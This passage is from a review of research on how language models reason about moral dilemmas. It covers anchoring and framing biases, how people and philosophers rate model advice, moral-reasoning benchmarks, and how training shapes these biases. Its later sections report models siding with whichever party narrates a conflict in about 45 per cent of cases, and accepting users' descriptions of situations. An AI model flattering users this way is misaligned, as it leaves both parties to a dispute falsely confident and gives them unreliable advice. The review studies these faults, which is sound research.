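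Only anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number, ran in the same direction as in people. Framing effects reliably ran the opposite way, so that models leaned towards the option that the wording steers people away from. Kraishan's experiment can't show why. Models may overcorrect for a bias they have read about, or the scenarios may differ from the human experiments in a way no one has noticed. Either way, irrelevant wording still changes the model's answer. The title of Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, suggests that the absence of a human bias is also a poor guide to decision quality more generally.

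Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering looked more promising than longer reasoning. When Kraishan tried this, anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios. If the instruction had no effect, all five would fall by luck about one time in 32 (½⁵), so the result is suggestive but not firm. The study collected 12,350 answers, but it had only five scenarios per bias, and repeating them more often couldn't make its conclusions about each bias much more certain.

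### Ratings by the public

People who read moral advice without knowing its source often prefer a language model's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 American adults compared ten pairs of answers about whether and why an act was wrong. University students wrote one answer in each pair and GPT-4 wrote the other. According to *The Psychologist*, people tended to rate GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational.

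*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a professional philosopher, a harder test than comparing it with undergraduates. The philosopher was Kwame Anthony Appiah of New York University, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 of these dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

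This shows that people like the model's advice, but it is weak evidence that the advice is better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such results should be treated with caution, given how hard the column's questions are. Appiah also has to entertain newspaper readers, while GPT-4o only had to answer the question.

Raters may also be rewarding good prose. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study by Aharoni and colleagues, makes this argument about their results. Matching the styles can reduce the problem. In the pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, GPT-4 was given a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Even then, raters could prefer advice they already agree with.

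The results from Cheung and colleagues show why ratings of single answers can mislead. GPT-4o was among the models that tended to answer "no" both to a question and to its reverse. Someone who reads only one piece of its advice sees a well-argued "no" and can't tell that the reverse question would have produced a "no" as well.

### Assessments by philosophers

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tested how well models judge arguments on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind. They collected 951 critiques of short texts and rated each for qualities such as correctness, clarity and how successfully it attacked its target. They assume that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that some objections to it are good and others bad.

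In one example, a writer claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection because the premise only states what somebody believes. The moral content comes from the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. Three human raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. Showing models worked examples prevented some of these mistakes.

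More capable models generally did better at this task, which is evidence that philosophical skill improves with general ability. But reasoning for longer typically didn't help. There are two reasons for caution about both results. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so the scores mostly measure agreement with one careful person. Models also wrote about half of the critiques, and those were disproportionately weak, so a system could score well partly by recognising how models write.

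Other philosophers have encountered AI-written work as referees. In the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), one wrote that such papers often contain an interesting idea that deserves a good paper by somebody. The commenter was also tired of AI-written papers arguing that AI can't know things, which seemed to make up about half of the total. Schwitzgebel is more sceptical, claiming that human experts "think differently and better" than language models. A reader of Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes this claim and doubts both parts. These are impressions of whatever people happened to submit, and they leave out AI-written papers that nobody recognised.

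The *AI Philosophy Competition* may provide better evidence. It invited essays on any philosophical topic, generated mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, and required entrants to explain how they had produced them. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) notes that the panel leans towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. Because entrants could also guide the AI and choose which essays to submit, a strong winner will show what a person and a model can do together, but not whether the model could have recognised its own best work.

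### Does general ability predict moral reasoning?

*MoReBench* (2025) compared models' scores for moral reasoning with their scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge, much as psychologists correlate people's intelligence scores with their performance on other tasks. Philosophers listed points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, such as the people it affects, and an automated judge checked which of these points each model covered in its written-out reasoning. Among the leading reasoning models, the other scores did not predict scores for moral reasoning. The largest model in a family was not always the best at moral reasoning.

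This looks like Stanovich and West's result for people, and the same two objections apply. The models were all leading systems and may have differed too little in ability, and the measure may have been poor.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give evidence for both objections. On 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68 and 72 per cent, and their ranking didn't match their age or general ability. Four much smaller models scored between 54 and 58 per cent, so ability seems to matter when models differ widely in it. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points broke the benchmark's rule that they should be general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 percentage points.

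Zhu and Lazar then gave models the philosophers' task of listing the points that a good analysis should cover. The three leading models' lists contained 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, and the four small models' lists contained 81 to 86 per cent. The test hardly distinguishes strong models from weak ones, which suggests that listing considerations is easy or that the judge was lenient about what counted as the same point. As Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, weighing considerations and reaching a recommendation is more advanced than identifying them, and it is the part that philosophers disagree about.

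The results on stability are more mixed. In Huang's study, Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no effect shrank from −0.91 to about −0.21 when the model reasoned at length. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of every kind with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to endorse the question's proposal fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as its reasoning effort increased. Kraishan, however, found no benefit from reasoning for either anchoring or framing effects.

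The two sets of results may differ because Huang's task is partly a matter of logic. A model that reasons through the question can work out that answering no to "Do you oppose this?" amounts to approving of it. An anchoring problem gives the model no contradiction to find, because each copy sees only one version. If this explanation is right, models resemble the students in Stanovich and West's studies, for whom ability helped mainly when a rule settled the answer and something in the task prompted them to apply it. The explanation is incomplete, though, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a bias toward the word "no" at maximum reasoning.

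### Causes in training

Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text. Llama's developer had trained another further to behave as a chatbot, and researchers had trained a third, called Centaur, on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards the word "no", so these didn't come straight from human writing. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's colleagues, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

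This partly undermines the comparison with people. Order effects in philosophers show that training doesn't remove a weakness that untrained people also have, whereas the models' weakness came from their training. The cause still has a human counterpart. Human approval is a poor signal on questions with no answer key, and it may reward a cautious answer regardless of the question. Weinberg and Clarke blame the same shortage of feedback for philosophers' failure to improve their case judgments.

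Myside bias also has a counterpart in language models. A model has no side of its own in most disputes, but it can adopt the user's. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a test that describes the same conflict from each party's point of view. In about 45 per cent of cases, the model sided with whoever was telling the story. If both parties asked such a model for advice, each would come away more confident of being right.

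In the paper's main experiment, training reduced one such fault but not two others. The researchers rewarded the model for its moral arguments, which it graded itself. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of pairs of difficult dilemmas before this training and 6.6 per cent afterwards. But the model sided with the narrator almost as often as before (44.0 per cent), and it accepted the user's description of a situation slightly more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2). Giving the original model demonstrations instead reduced the changes of verdict to 2.1 per cent, but raised acceptance of the user's description to 29 per cent.

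Training against one bias therefore does not necessarily help with another, as both Egler and Ross, and Horvath and Wiegmann, concluded about philosophers. But correcting a specific bias clearly works in models, whereas neither familiarity nor instructions to reflect worked for the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

Models also show something like the human habit of answering without checking. In Huang's study, several models could choose how much to reason. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of its answers to moral dilemmas, and Sonnet 5 in 99.1 per cent. Developers can require a model to reason, but Kraishan's results suggest that this alone may not be enough.
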